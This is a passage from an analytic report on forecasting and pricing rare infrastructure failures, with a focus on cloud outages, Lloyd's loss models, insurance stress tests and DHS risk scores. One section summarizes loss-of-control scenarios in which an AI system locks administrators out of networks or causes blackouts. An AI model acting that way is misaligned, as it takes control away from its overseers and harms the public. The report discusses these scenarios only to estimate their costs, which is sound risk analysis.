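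The effect depended on how the experts thought. Tetlock calls people "foxes" if they draw on many ideas and revise their views easily, and "hedgehogs" if they explain most things with one theory. Foxes were the better forecasters overall. But Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* recounts that their scores fell after the scenario exercises, while the hedgehogs' scores did not change, because they dismissed any scenario that did not fit their theory. Econlib adds that scores fell most among foxes who specialized in the topic. The open-minded specialists an organization might reasonably invite to a scenario workshop are therefore the people most likely to leave with inflated probabilities.

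This result is consistent with the fault-tree experiments, though the two seem to conflict at first. In both cases, people gave more weight to the possibilities they were considering. The students' shares had to add up to 100, so giving more to the causes they could see left less for the missing ones. Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that totaled more than 100 percent, so they could raise their estimates for every outcome they imagined.

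Public discussion of a danger can have a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues describe how scientists working on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) drew attention to remote risks in the 1970s and soon regretted it, because speculation made the hazards seem real. They also found that people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, although strokes killed about 11 times as many Americans. Attacks on data centers make more dramatic stories than faulty software updates, so people may well overestimate how often attacks cause outages compared with updates.

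### Evidence that scenarios help

Scenario consultants often present their method as a cure for overconfidence. Slovic and colleagues report that when researchers ask people for a range that should contain the true value 98 percent of the time, the true value falls outside it 20 to 50 percent of the time. In experiments that Schoemaker published in 1993, MBA students forecast ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, and widened them after using scenarios. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios use one bias to counteract another, because a detailed story makes unlikely outcomes seem more probable, which helps people whose ranges are too narrow.

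Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite. Their psychology undergraduates forecast matters such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who used scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest two possible reasons for the disagreement. Schoemaker had no control group, and his MBA students were more familiar with what they were forecasting than the undergraduates were.

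In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) report an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, for example as losses rather than gains. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated that quality themselves.

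Phadnis and colleagues ran their own experiments with experts who had a real decision to make. American transportation agencies invited shippers, carriers, planners and others to workshops about investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert judged the investments before the workshop, then after a morning spent on one scenario, and again after an afternoon comparing all the scenarios. At a state transportation department, the experts changed 55 percent of 343 judgments, and the share in favor of investing fell from 80 percent to 73 percent. Experts at a seaport changed 69 percent of 285 judgments, but their average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814.

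Scenarios changed what the experts recommended without making them more or less confident overall. Experts usually came to favor investments that were useful in their assigned scenario and to turn against those that were not. After comparing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of investing. The study had no control group because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so some of the changes may have come from a day of discussion with colleagues.

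*Overcoming strategic persistence* gives further evidence that imagining different futures helps. Players who had done this found it easier to change strategy in a business simulation that they could not win otherwise.

### Why the results differ

The researchers measured different things. Tversky and Kahneman asked people for the probability of a specific rare event, Schoemaker measured how wide a range people gave, and Meissner and Wulf studied how people chose between options. Only Tetlock compared people's answers with what later happened. None of the favorable experiments shows that scenarios make anyone better at estimating the probability of an attack.

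Much of the disagreement disappears if scenarios make people take more possibilities seriously. Whether that helps depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a planner expects any cloud outage to last between two and eight hours. After reading a scenario, the planner widens the range to between one hour and three days, which is an improvement if some outages last for days. The same planner might also raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a drone attack from 1 percent to 10 percent, although the scenario contains no evidence about how often such attacks happen.

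Experts in the transportation workshops would also have made different recommendations at noon if they had drawn a different scenario that morning. Scenario writers can be influenced too. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes studies with managers, executives and postgraduates in which real but one-sided views of the business environment greatly changed the scenarios participants developed.

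Tversky and Kahneman's advice is compatible with nearly all of these results. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but warn against using them as the main way to assess probabilities.

### The arithmetic of chains

Under the multiplication rule of Stergiopoulos and colleagues, a failure has a 41 percent chance of passing through four links at 80 percent each. If six such links connect a cyberattack to a shortage of medicines, and they are independent, the chance is

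0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26.

A reader who finds every step of a scenario likely may judge the whole scenario likely too. But an estimate of 80 percent for the whole scenario would be three times too high.

Real links are often correlated, and this raises the figure. A long outage, for example, makes every link more likely to fail, because batteries run down and stocks run out. Suppose that half of all outages are long and half are short, and that each link passes the failure on 98 percent of the time in a long outage and 62 percent of the time in a short one. The average for each link is still 80 percent, but the chance for the chain is now

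½ × 0.98⁶ + ½ × 0.62⁶ ≈ 0.47.

An analyst who multiplied the averages would have underrated the chain by almost half.

Ignoring correlation distorts estimates for backup systems even more. If a data center has three backups that each fail independently 5 percent of the time, all three fail together once in 8,000 times. If there is also a 1 percent chance that one event disables all of them, they fail together about once in 100 times. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the electrical cables for the safety systems were too close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core.

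Detail and omission can mislead the same reader in opposite directions. Imagine that ten unrelated chains of events could each take a hospital's records offline this year, each with a 2 percent chance. A think tank describes one of them so well that readers put its chance at 6 percent. The chance that at least one of the ten happens is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Readers who treat the described chain as the whole danger overestimate that chain's probability by a factor of three and underestimate the total probability by about the same factor. A longer report might not correct them. If the think tank described all ten chains equally well and readers put each at 6 percent, they would arrive at a total of 46 percent, which is far too high. Something similar happened to Tetlock's experts.

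### What twenty quiet years show

Counting past attacks may not avoid these problems, because the count for rare events is often zero, and a count of zero is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

Suppose that a country has had no attack of a certain kind for twenty years. If the yearly chance is p and stays the same, the chance of twenty quiet years is (1 − p)²⁰. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p at which such luck would have had only a 5 percent chance:

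(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The quiet record is therefore consistent with a yearly chance anywhere from close to zero to about 14 percent. The country would need 299 quiet years to bring the upper limit down to 1 percent.

Analysts can collect data faster by combining records from many sites. A hundred data centers observed for three years provide 300 site-years of data. This method works for independent events such as kitchen fires, but a war can bring attacks on several sites in one week. It also assumes that the yearly chance of an event stays constant, and an attacker who changes targets can make old records irrelevant.

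A base rate from comparable cases is better where one exists, but people do not always use it. About 1 in 300 dams fails when its reservoir first fills. In 1980, four years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed, Slovic and colleagues wrote that engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for new dams.

Rare events also make it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the true yearly chance of an attack is 5 percent, a forecaster who correctly says 5 percent scores 0.0025 in a quiet year, while one who says 1 percent gets a better score of 0.0001. There is a 36 percent chance of twenty quiet years in a row, in which case two decades of scoring would favor the wrong forecaster.

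Goodwin and Wright (2010), in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, reviewed forecasting methods and scenario planning and concluded that all of them are problematic for this purpose. They recommend that an organization protect itself against bad events whatever their probability, or set up its planning so that people challenge their own thinking. For example, one member of a group can argue against the favored plan, or the group can develop a rival plan from opposite assumptions.

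But protection costs money, so the probability of an outage still matters at some point. If a hospital's backup system costs $1 million a year and would prevent a loss of $20 million, it pays for itself only if the yearly chance of the outage is above 5 percent. The hospital can't determine from twenty years without an outage whether the chance is above or below that. In practice, the backup is easier to justify if it also helps during ordinary failures, which happen often enough to count.

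### Breaking a scenario into questions

One remedy for the conjunction fallacy is to estimate the probability of each step in a scenario, given the steps before it, and multiply the estimates, rather than judge the whole story at once. For example, an analyst can ask how many of 100 attacks of this kind would shut the data center down, and then how many of 100 such shutdowns would last more than two days.

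Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that the counting and the separate questions both help. They asked students to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many had had one and were over 55. The table shows how many students gave a higher estimate for the combination in each version of the question.

| | Asked only about heart attacks and the combination | Also asked how many men were over 55 |
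|---|---|---|
| Answers as percentages | 65% made the error | 31% |
| Answers as numbers out of 100 men | 25% | 11% |

This is a large improvement for a small change in wording. The improvement was on a simple survey question, though, and Tversky and Kahneman had much less success with a problem about a person's character. They conclude that breaking a judgment into parts gives some protection, but that intuition still affects each part.

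Small errors in the estimates for each link also compound. If the true chance for each of six links is 80 percent and an analyst puts each at 90 percent, the estimate for the chain is 53 percent instead of 26 percent. To allow for correlation, analysts have to estimate the chance of each step given that all the earlier steps have happened. For example, they should estimate the chance that a hospital runs out of supplies after two days without deliveries, not on an average day. Asking questions about one chain also won't uncover other chains that nobody thought of.

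### Asking experts

When there are no data for a link, analysts can ask experts for estimates, a process called elicitation. A common form is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see or discuss the group's answers, and then revise their own.

Experts are often too sure of themselves. Slovic and colleagues cite a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50 percent chance of containing the right answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

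The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a 1980 experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who have a heart attack die of it, and their average answer was about 13,000. Another group estimated how many people survive a heart attack for each one who dies, and their answers implied only 131 deaths per 100,000. The actual figure was 16,250. Anyone asking for probability estimates for a data center scenario should therefore ask each question in more than one way and look into any large difference between the answers.

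*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example of elicitation that also used language models as stand-ins for experts. Researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI and other organizations built nine models of cyberattacks, including an attack that disrupts infrastructure, to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. Each model divides an attack into steps and combines estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers then drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range of possible losses rather than a single figure.

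Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the models in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Their estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. Language models playing the part of experts gave probabilities similar to the human experts' but often gave lower quantities, which led to a lower total risk. They also expressed less uncertainty.

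Nobody knows the true values, so this comparison cannot show whether the people or the language models were closer to them. The models' narrower ranges are still a reason for caution, because human experts' ranges are often already too narrow. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They see the main benefit as letting experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult with a purely narrative scenario.

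Analysts can also correct estimates after collecting them. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) describes methods that adjust a person's probabilities until they are consistent with the rules of probability, which can make them more accurate. The simplest correction for Tetlock's experts would be to divide every estimate by 1.58, so that the total is 100 percent. This would lower a 30 percent estimate for Quebec's secession to 19 percent. But if an expert exaggerated one outcome more than another, that error would remain.

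### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions about the future, and the organizers score them once the answers are known. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, studied a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Less than one hour of training in probability judgment improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with a control group. The improvement is modest, but few other remedies have been shown to work when tested against real events.

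Tournaments work best with questions whose answers are known within months, but forecasts can be scored over much longer periods. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Expertise can therefore help with forecasting rare and slow events, but one cannot assume that it will.

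A forecasting tournament on data center attacks would need a question with a clear threshold and date, such as whether, before the end of next year, a physical attack will keep a large provider's data center offline for at least 24 hours. Forecasters could answer it every year, alongside related questions about more frequent events, such as drone strikes on power stations. Those who do well on the questions about frequent events deserve more trust on the rare one, although their skill may not carry over fully.

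Conditional questions are harder to score, because organizers have to cancel them if the condition is not met. In the earlier chain of six links, with a 5 percent yearly chance of an attack, the last link can be tested only if an attack happens and the first five links all pass the failure on. The chance of that is about 1.6 percent a year, so a forecaster's estimate for the last link could go untested for decades.

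Many of the later links in a cascade can occur without an attack. A hospital has to fall back on the same local copy of its records whether it loses the originals to a software fault or a drone strike. Before each winter, forecasters can estimate how many hospitals will keep working through their next cloud outage, then check those estimates against the accidental outages that follow.

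## Pricing the loss of a cloud provider: the Lloyd's scenario of 2018 and its successors

Insurers have already sold policies that cover cloud outages, so they need to know how large the claims would be if a major provider failed, even without a good forecast of outages. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published *Cloud Down* with the risk modeling firm AIR Worldwide in January 2018. *Cloud Down* estimates the losses of American businesses if a large cloud provider stopped working for several days.

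The dollar figures are now out of date because they rest on data from about 2014 to 2017, when far fewer companies relied on the cloud and hardly any relied on AI services. The method has lasted longer, and researchers published a new model based on it in July 2026.

### From an outage to a dollar figure

AIR started with a list of 12.4 million American businesses and worked out which cloud providers they used. For some companies it had data from BitSight, a security firm that looks for traces of providers in websites, internet address records and job advertisements. For the others, AIR used averages for companies of similar size in the same industry.

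Insurers usually skip this step and assume that a provider serves the same share of their customers as it does of the whole market. Lloyd's tests that assumption on Dyn, a company that directed internet traffic to websites and suffered an outage in October 2016. Dyn had about 4 percent of its market. When researchers drew random samples of 100 companies, only about a fifth contained exactly four Dyn customers, and another fifth contained six or more.

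In the main scenario, the provider fails in all its regions at once, so keeping a copy in another of its regions does not help customers. Service returns gradually between the third and the sixth day. The cause of the outage does not affect the calculation. Lloyd's had no example of such an event. Of 74 earlier outages at four large providers, the longest lasted three and a half days, and the two that affected every region of a provider ended within about half a day.

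AIR calculated what each company loses per day as

daily loss = (annual revenue ÷ 365) × online share × gross profit ratio.

The online share is the part of an industry's revenue that comes from electronic orders. The gross profit ratio is the part of revenue left after production costs. The calculation uses this ratio because a company that produces less also spends less on materials. In 2014, American manufacturers received 60.9 percent of their revenue through electronic orders, and retailers received 6.4 percent. If a manufacturer and a retailer each had revenue of $365 million a year and a gross profit ratio of 30 percent, the manufacturer would lose about $183,000 a day and the retailer about $19,000.

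Lloyd's assumes that 80 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue get a backup plan working within a week, compared with half of smaller companies. The backup, which may be another provider or paper, cuts the daily loss by 30 to 50 percent. After the service returns, a company needs another one to seven days to get back to normal, and its losses shrink steadily over that time.

Lloyd's gives the example of a company that loses $1 a day. It starts a backup after two days that cuts the loss by 40 percent, gets its service back after five days and recovers in one more. Its total loss is

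2 × $1 + 3 × $0.60 + ½ × $0.60 = $4.10.

### What the outage would have cost

The table gives Lloyd's central estimates of the total loss to American businesses, insured or not. Lloyd's does not name the providers.

| Provider's rank by market share | Outage of 0.5 to 1 day | 3 to 6 days | 5.5 to 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $5.9 billion | $14.7 billion | $23.8 billion |
| 3rd | $2.8 billion | $6.9 billion | $11.2 billion |
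| 10th | $0.85 billion | $2.1 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 15th | $0.43 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |

An outage of three to six days lasts six times as long as one of half a day to a day but costs only two and a half times as much, partly because companies keep losing money after the service returns. On Lloyd's figures, they take about 2.7 days on average to recover, which costs as much as 1.3 days of full loss. Most of the loss from an 18-hour outage therefore comes after the provider has fixed the problem.

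People have quoted the estimated loss from an outage of three to six days in several ways. The press release, Lloyd's *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy* (2018), rounds the estimate for the largest provider to $15 billion and adds a 95 percent confidence interval of $11 billion to $19 billion. The technology magazine eWeek put the top of that interval in its headline, *Lloyd's Estimates the Impact of a U.S. Cloud Outage at $19 Billion* (2018). Others quote a wider range of $5.3 billion to $19 billion for a "top three" provider, which runs from the low end for the third-largest provider to the high end for the largest. This range is not a confidence interval, because it combines the difference between two companies with the uncertainty about each.

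Insurers would have paid about $2.75 billion of the $14.7 billion total loss, or 19 percent. Businesses outside the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, would have borne 63 percent of the total.

Manufacturers would have lost $8.6 billion, or 58 percent of the total. Wholesale and retail trade would have lost $3.6 billion, information companies $847 million, finance and insurance $447 million, and transportation and warehousing $439 million. Lloyd's groups health care with farming, construction, utilities, public administration and several other industries, and the whole group would have lost $32 million, or 0.2 percent.

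These figures result from measuring losses by online orders. Factories receive most of their orders electronically and hospitals receive hardly any, so a hospital that cannot open its patient records is counted as losing almost nothing. Lloyd's acknowledges that it leaves some things out, including patient records and banks' client data, but a reader who sees only the ranking might conclude that the outage would barely affect hospitals.

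Lopez and Nkameni (2026) make a similar objection in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*. A company that sells nothing online may also have to stop work if its staff cannot use their software.

### What the confidence interval covers

AIR calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random values for when each company gets its service back, when its backup starts, how much the backup helps and how long the company takes to recover. For the largest provider, 95 percent of the resulting totals were between $11.3 billion and $19.0 billion.

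The interval therefore covers uncertainty about these four values, within ranges that AIR chose. It does not cover the possibility that the outage lasts longer than six days. For an outage of 5.5 to 11 days, the interval is $18.6 billion to $29.7 billion, which barely overlaps the first. The first interval is also valid only if the formula for daily losses is correct. If the right measure were a company's whole revenue rather than its online share, the total would be several times higher and far outside the interval.

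The calculation also leaves out several costs, including lawsuits, fines, reputational damage, the wages of idle staff and the cloud provider's own losses. It covers losses only among the provider's direct customers, so it describes a common-cause failure without the cascade that might follow. On the other hand, it overstates losses by treating delayed sales as lost, when a factory that cannot take orders for four days may receive most of them the following week. The study does not show whether this overstatement is larger than the omissions.

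The interval also does not measure how likely the outage is. Lloyd's mentions extreme scenarios that occur once in hundreds of years in its conclusion, but it does not calculate a frequency for this one.

### Why the estimate of 2017 was higher

Six months earlier, *Counting the cost* (Maynard, 2017), a report by Lloyd's and the analytics firm Cyence, had estimated a much higher cost, $53 billion, for an extreme attack on cloud services. In this scenario, activists tamper with software that several cloud providers share.

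The $53 billion is the average of the simulated losses for an extreme event. Lloyd's press release, *Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (2017), explains this and says the loss could be as low as $15 billion or as high as $121 billion. Journalists have nonetheless described the $53 billion as a worst case, for example in eWeek's *Global Cloud Shutdown Could Result in $53B in Losses, Report Finds* (2017).

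| | *Counting the cost* (2017) | *Cloud Down* (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | Several providers that share software | One provider, in all its regions |
| Duration | 2.5 to 3 days | 3 to 6 days |
| Where losses count | United States, Canada, Britain, Europe | United States |
| Loss per company | Lost income and extra expenses | Gross profit on online orders |
| Average total | $53.1 billion | $14.7 billion |
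| 95 percent interval | $15.6 billion to $121.4 billion | $11.3 billion to $19.0 billion |
| Loss in finance | $16.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Insured share | 15 percent | 19 percent |

Trevor Maynard, then head of innovation at Lloyd's, told eWeek that the two totals are not directly comparable because the studies cover different countries and calculate losses differently. Geography might double the loss, since Canada, Britain and the rest of Europe together had an economy of roughly the same size as the American one. But the loss in finance, which accounts for over two fifths of the gap between the totals, is 37 times higher in the 2017 study, so most of the difference in that sector probably comes from how the losses were calculated.

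The number of providers that fail explains part of the remaining gap. The definition of a loss probably matters more in finance, because a bank whose customers cannot log in loses income but few online orders. Maynard expected financial companies to suffer heavily for this reason, and pointed to 2012 attacks that kept customers of American banks out of their accounts. Duration cannot explain the gap, since the 2017 outage is the shorter one.

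The two intervals overlap between $15.6 billion and $19.0 billion, but the studies estimate different quantities, so the overlap does not show that they agree. Adjusting either total for inflation would not give a reliable current figure, because cloud use, online sales and insurance have all changed, and each enters the calculation separately.

### A formula for long and short outages

Lopez and Nkameni turn Lloyd's timeline into a general formula. It uses four quantities:

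- **T** is the length of the provider's outage.
- **U** is the time until the customer's backup starts.
- **V** is the time the customer needs to recover after the service returns.
- **b** is the share of the normal daily loss that remains while the backup is running.

If the backup starts before the outage ends, the customer's total loss, measured in days of full loss, is

L = U + b(T − U) + bV/2.

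The customer bears the full loss until the backup starts and a reduced loss until the service returns. The last term is half of bV because the loss falls steadily to zero during the recovery. If the backup does not start in time, or there is none, the loss is

L = T + V/2.

Take a three-day outage in which the backup starts after one day and leaves 40 percent of the loss, and recovery takes two days. The customer loses

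1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2/2 = 2.2 days,

compared with 3 + 2/2 = 4 days without a backup. At a full loss of $50,000 a day, the backup saves $90,000.

Now take an outage of 180 days, which physical destruction could cause. The customer moves to another provider after 14 days, the new arrangement leaves only 10 percent of the loss, and recovery takes 10 days. The loss is

14 + 0.1 × 166 + 0.1 × 10/2 = 31.1 days,

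compared with 180 + 10/2 = 185 days without a backup. In the three-day outage, having no backup nearly doubles the loss. In this one, it makes the loss six times as large.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the 180-day example | Days of full loss |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1 |
| Outage lasts 90 days | 22.1 |
| Outage lasts 360 days | 49.1 |
| Backup starts after 60 days | 72.5 |
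| Backup leaves 40 percent of the loss | 82.4 |
| No backup | 185 |

Once the backup is running, each extra day of outage adds only a tenth of a full day's loss, so doubling the length of the outage adds less loss than starting the backup six weeks late. Analysts therefore need a careful estimate of backup quality more than one of repair time.

The simulations of Lopez and Nkameni show something similar for short outages. In one version with 5,000 small and medium-sized companies, those whose backup started in time had outages of 2.8 days on average and lost about €5,300. The others lost about €6,200, although their outages were half as long.

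The formula is less reliable for very long outages because it assumes that each day costs the same, whereas a company that cannot operate for months may go bankrupt or lose its customers for good. The 185-day figure is therefore better read as a warning than as an estimate.

A more serious problem is that Lopez and Nkameni assume that each company's backup is independent of the others and of the length of the outage. Lloyd's also assumes that the time until a backup starts depends only on the individual company. In a large outage, thousands of customers would look for spare computers at once. The first might find them in a day, while the last might wait months, especially if they need AI chips. A company can test its backup every year and still find that its backup provider has no spare capacity.

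### How one assumption became another

Lopez and Nkameni took several of their values from Lloyd's, and two of those values make the backups look better than they do in the Lloyd's original.

Lloyd's assumes that a backup removes 30 to 50 percent of the loss, which leaves 50 to 70 percent. Lopez and Nkameni let the remaining share vary between 30 and 50 percent, so they may have mistaken the reduction for the remainder. In the three-day example, raising the remaining share from 40 percent, the middle of their range, to 60 percent, the middle of Lloyd's, increases the loss from 2.2 days to 2.8.

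They also assume that 20 percent of companies have no backup in time, and describe this as close to Lloyd's average. Lloyd's uses 20 percent for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. They simulate smaller companies, for which Lloyd's uses 50 percent.

Neither problem affects the formula, and Lopez and Nkameni present their numbers as an illustration. But Lloyd's derived its figures from business surveys and conversations with insurers, because there were few long outages to learn from. When a later study borrows such figures, readers may mistake the agreement between the two for confirmation, although both are based on the same judgment.

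### The European stress scenario

An insurer can use this kind of model for a stress test, in which it assumes a severe event and checks whether it could pay the claims. Lopez and Nkameni recount that in 2023 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, the EU's insurance supervisor, named cloud outage as one of the key scenarios for testing cyber insurance.

An example shows why the regulator is concerned. Suppose that 400 of an insurer's customers use the same cloud provider, and that each would claim $110,000 after an interruption. If interruptions hit customers separately and each customer has a 5 percent chance of one in a year, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, or $2.2 million. If the provider fails for everyone, all 400 customers claim in the same week and the insurer owes $44 million, which it may not have even if it charged every customer a sensible premium.

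Home insurers have the same problem with floods and respond by limiting how many houses they cover in one valley. Lopez and Nkameni propose the equivalent for cloud providers. Their method is to find a mix of customers that brings in a required income while limiting both the ordinary variation in claims and the claims that would follow if all of a provider's users lost service together.

Premiums rise with expected losses, so insurers collect more from customers of unreliable providers. In most versions of an invented market with five providers, the provider with an 81 percent yearly chance of interruption received the largest share of the recommended mix, despite the penalty for concentrated losses. An insurer that needs a high income may therefore be most exposed to the provider most likely to fail.

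### Losses that pass from one sector to another

All of these estimates cover only the companies that use the provider directly. Lopez and Nkameni also cite Eling and colleagues, who in 2023 projected what a massive cloud failure would cost an entire economy, as evidence that the losses could be huge. An estimate for a whole economy has to include companies that lose suppliers or customers because of the outage.

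Economists often use input-output models for such questions. These models start from tables of what each sector buys from the others. The analyst turns the purchases into fixed coefficients for how much one sector loses per dollar lost in another, then solves for all the losses together.

Suppose that an economy has two sectors, manufacturing and transport, and that a cloud outage directly costs each of them $10 million a day in output. Each dollar of lost transport stops 60 cents of manufacturing, because parts do not arrive. Each dollar of lost manufacturing removes 10 cents of transport, because there is less to carry. If M and R are the total losses in manufacturing and transport, in millions of dollars, then

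M = 10 + 0.6R

R = 10 + 0.1M.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives M = 16 + 0.06M, so M is about 17.0 and R about 11.7. The total loss is $28.7 million a day, of which $20 million is direct and $8.7 million comes from the links between the sectors.

The analyst can get the same result by following the losses in rounds. The initial $10 million loss in transport causes a $6 million loss in manufacturing, and the initial $10 million loss in manufacturing causes a $1 million loss in transport. Those new losses cause smaller ones, and the additions soon become negligible. This cascade always fades as long as the coefficients are small enough, unlike the abrupt collapse in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues.

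The main objection to fixed coefficients is that they ignore substitution. A manufacturer whose usual carrier is offline can hire another one or use parts from its warehouse. If this cuts the first coefficient from 0.6 to 0.3, the indirect loss falls from $8.7 million to $4.7 million, and the total falls to $24.7 million. The real coefficient also changes over time. It may be close to zero on the first day, while the warehouse is full, and much higher in the second week.

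The coefficients can also be too low. The tables record how much a sector spends on an input, which is a poor guide to how much the sector depends on it. A hospital might spend 1 percent of its budget on cloud services but be unable to admit patients normally without them. A model based on spending would treat the cloud provider as a minor supplier.

Lloyd's $14.7 billion estimate measures lost gross profit, while an input-output model usually works with lost output, which is larger. Entering the estimate directly into such a model would give a total that means very little.

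### Pricing a story by analogy

Narrative scenarios usually lack the data for any of these models, so some analysts price them by finding a similar past disaster. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research do this in the *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) for scenarios in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios, of which only 12 were specific enough to price.

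In one of the 12, an AI security system locks administrators out of American computer networks, and hospitals, ports and other infrastructure slow to a crawl. Stix and colleagues thought the effects resembled those of a severe hurricane and used two real hurricanes to set a range.

Hurricane Maria caused $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87 percent of the island's annual economic output. The same percentage of American output in 2024 is $25.4 trillion, which is the high estimate. The low estimate is $1.28 trillion, based on Hurricane Sandy hitting the whole country as hard as it hit New York and New Jersey in 2012. The average of the two is $13.3 trillion.

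The choice of average has a large effect. When one estimate is 20 times the other, the ordinary average is just over half the larger estimate. The geometric mean is $5.7 trillion. Nothing in the scenario favors either average.

The comparison with output is also doubtful, because dividing hurricane damage by annual output makes lost wealth look like lost production. Much of the damage from a hurricane is to houses, roads and power lines, which a software failure leaves standing. That wealth took decades to accumulate, so its loss can exceed a year's output even if most people soon return to work.

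American output was about $29.2 trillion in 2024, so half of the economy would have to stop for eleven months to lose the estimated $13.3 trillion. The story describes a slow recovery but gives no reason to expect one that slow. Stopping half of the economy for one month would cost about $1.2 trillion, close to the figure based on Sandy.

The analogy could be too mild in one respect. After Maria, Puerto Rico received help from the mainland. If every state had the same problem at once, there would be fewer people to send.

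Stix and colleagues price another scenario in a way that is easier to check. An AI system causes blackouts, and they assume that 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. They multiply the missing electricity by estimates of what customers lose for each megawatt-hour they do not receive:

82 million MWh × $10,000 = $820 billion

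246 million MWh × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion.

(The *Playbook* misprints the first result as $0.82 billion, but uses the correct value in its average of $2.26 trillion.) A reader who thinks 5 percent is too high can change it and recalculate. The price is the weak point because it is based on outages of 8 to 16 hours. Over three months, people would buy generators and move their work to hours when there is power, but some businesses would also close.

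In 2017, Lloyd's calculated a loss of $53 billion and then compared it with Hurricane Sandy's $50 billion to $70 billion to give readers a sense of scale. Its estimate doesn't depend on whether the comparison is a good one, whereas the *Playbook* bases its estimate on hurricane losses.

An analyst could try to price Al Neyadi's disruption scenario by analogy with *Cloud Down*, which at least concerns the same kind of failure. But without a duration or number of users, the estimate could range from $430 million to $23.8 billion in 2018 prices. The low figure assumes that the center mattered as much to American business as the fifteenth-largest provider did and was down for less than a day. The high figure assumes that it mattered as much as the largest provider and was down for 5.5 to 11 days.

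## US terrorism risk scores and the attacker who adapts

Lloyd's estimated the cost of a cloud outage without estimating how likely one was. Officials who have to decide which sites to protect need both figures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) combined them in a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability that someone attacks a target, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. If a site has a 2 percent chance of an attack this year, half of such attacks succeed, and a successful attack costs $500 million, the expected loss is $5 million a year.

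The formula gives officials one number per site, so they can compare a bridge with a power station. But attackers also choose between sites, and they can switch targets when the defenses change.

### Where the formula works

Engineers used a version of the formula in the nineteenth century to forecast floods on the Thames, according to the *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) by the National Research Council, the part of the US National Academies that advises the government on science. For a flood, the threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails, and the consequence is the resulting damage. Engineers can estimate the threat from decades of river records, and strengthening a levee does not change where the rain falls.

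Even floods involve some feedback, because people build more houses behind a stronger levee. Still, the council judged the department's natural hazard models near the state of the art. It found none of the department's other risk methods adequate for making decisions, because no one had tested whether their results were valid.

Some of the problems came from the numbers officials put into the formula. FEMA, the DHS agency that awards preparedness grants, lacked the staff and time to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it set the value to 1 for all of them. A city that spent heavily on protection would therefore have kept the same score. For most grants, FEMA gave threat a weight of 20 percent and consequence 80 percent, and consequence depended mainly on population. The council concluded that the score was roughly a measure of population.

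Another DHS method rated the fences, gates and guards at a group of sites and averaged the ratings into an index. In an example with invented data, improvements raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, which the department presented as a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability. The council could not tell whether this meant 31 percent fewer deaths, 31 percent lower losses or only a change in the index. It added that if each figure could be off by 20 percent, the sites might have been better protected before the improvements than after.

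The contractors behind a third tool told the council's committee that experts had checked its results and that they had adjusted the model whenever a result was counterintuitive. Experts can learn little from a model that has been adjusted to match what they already believe.

### A probability for every decision

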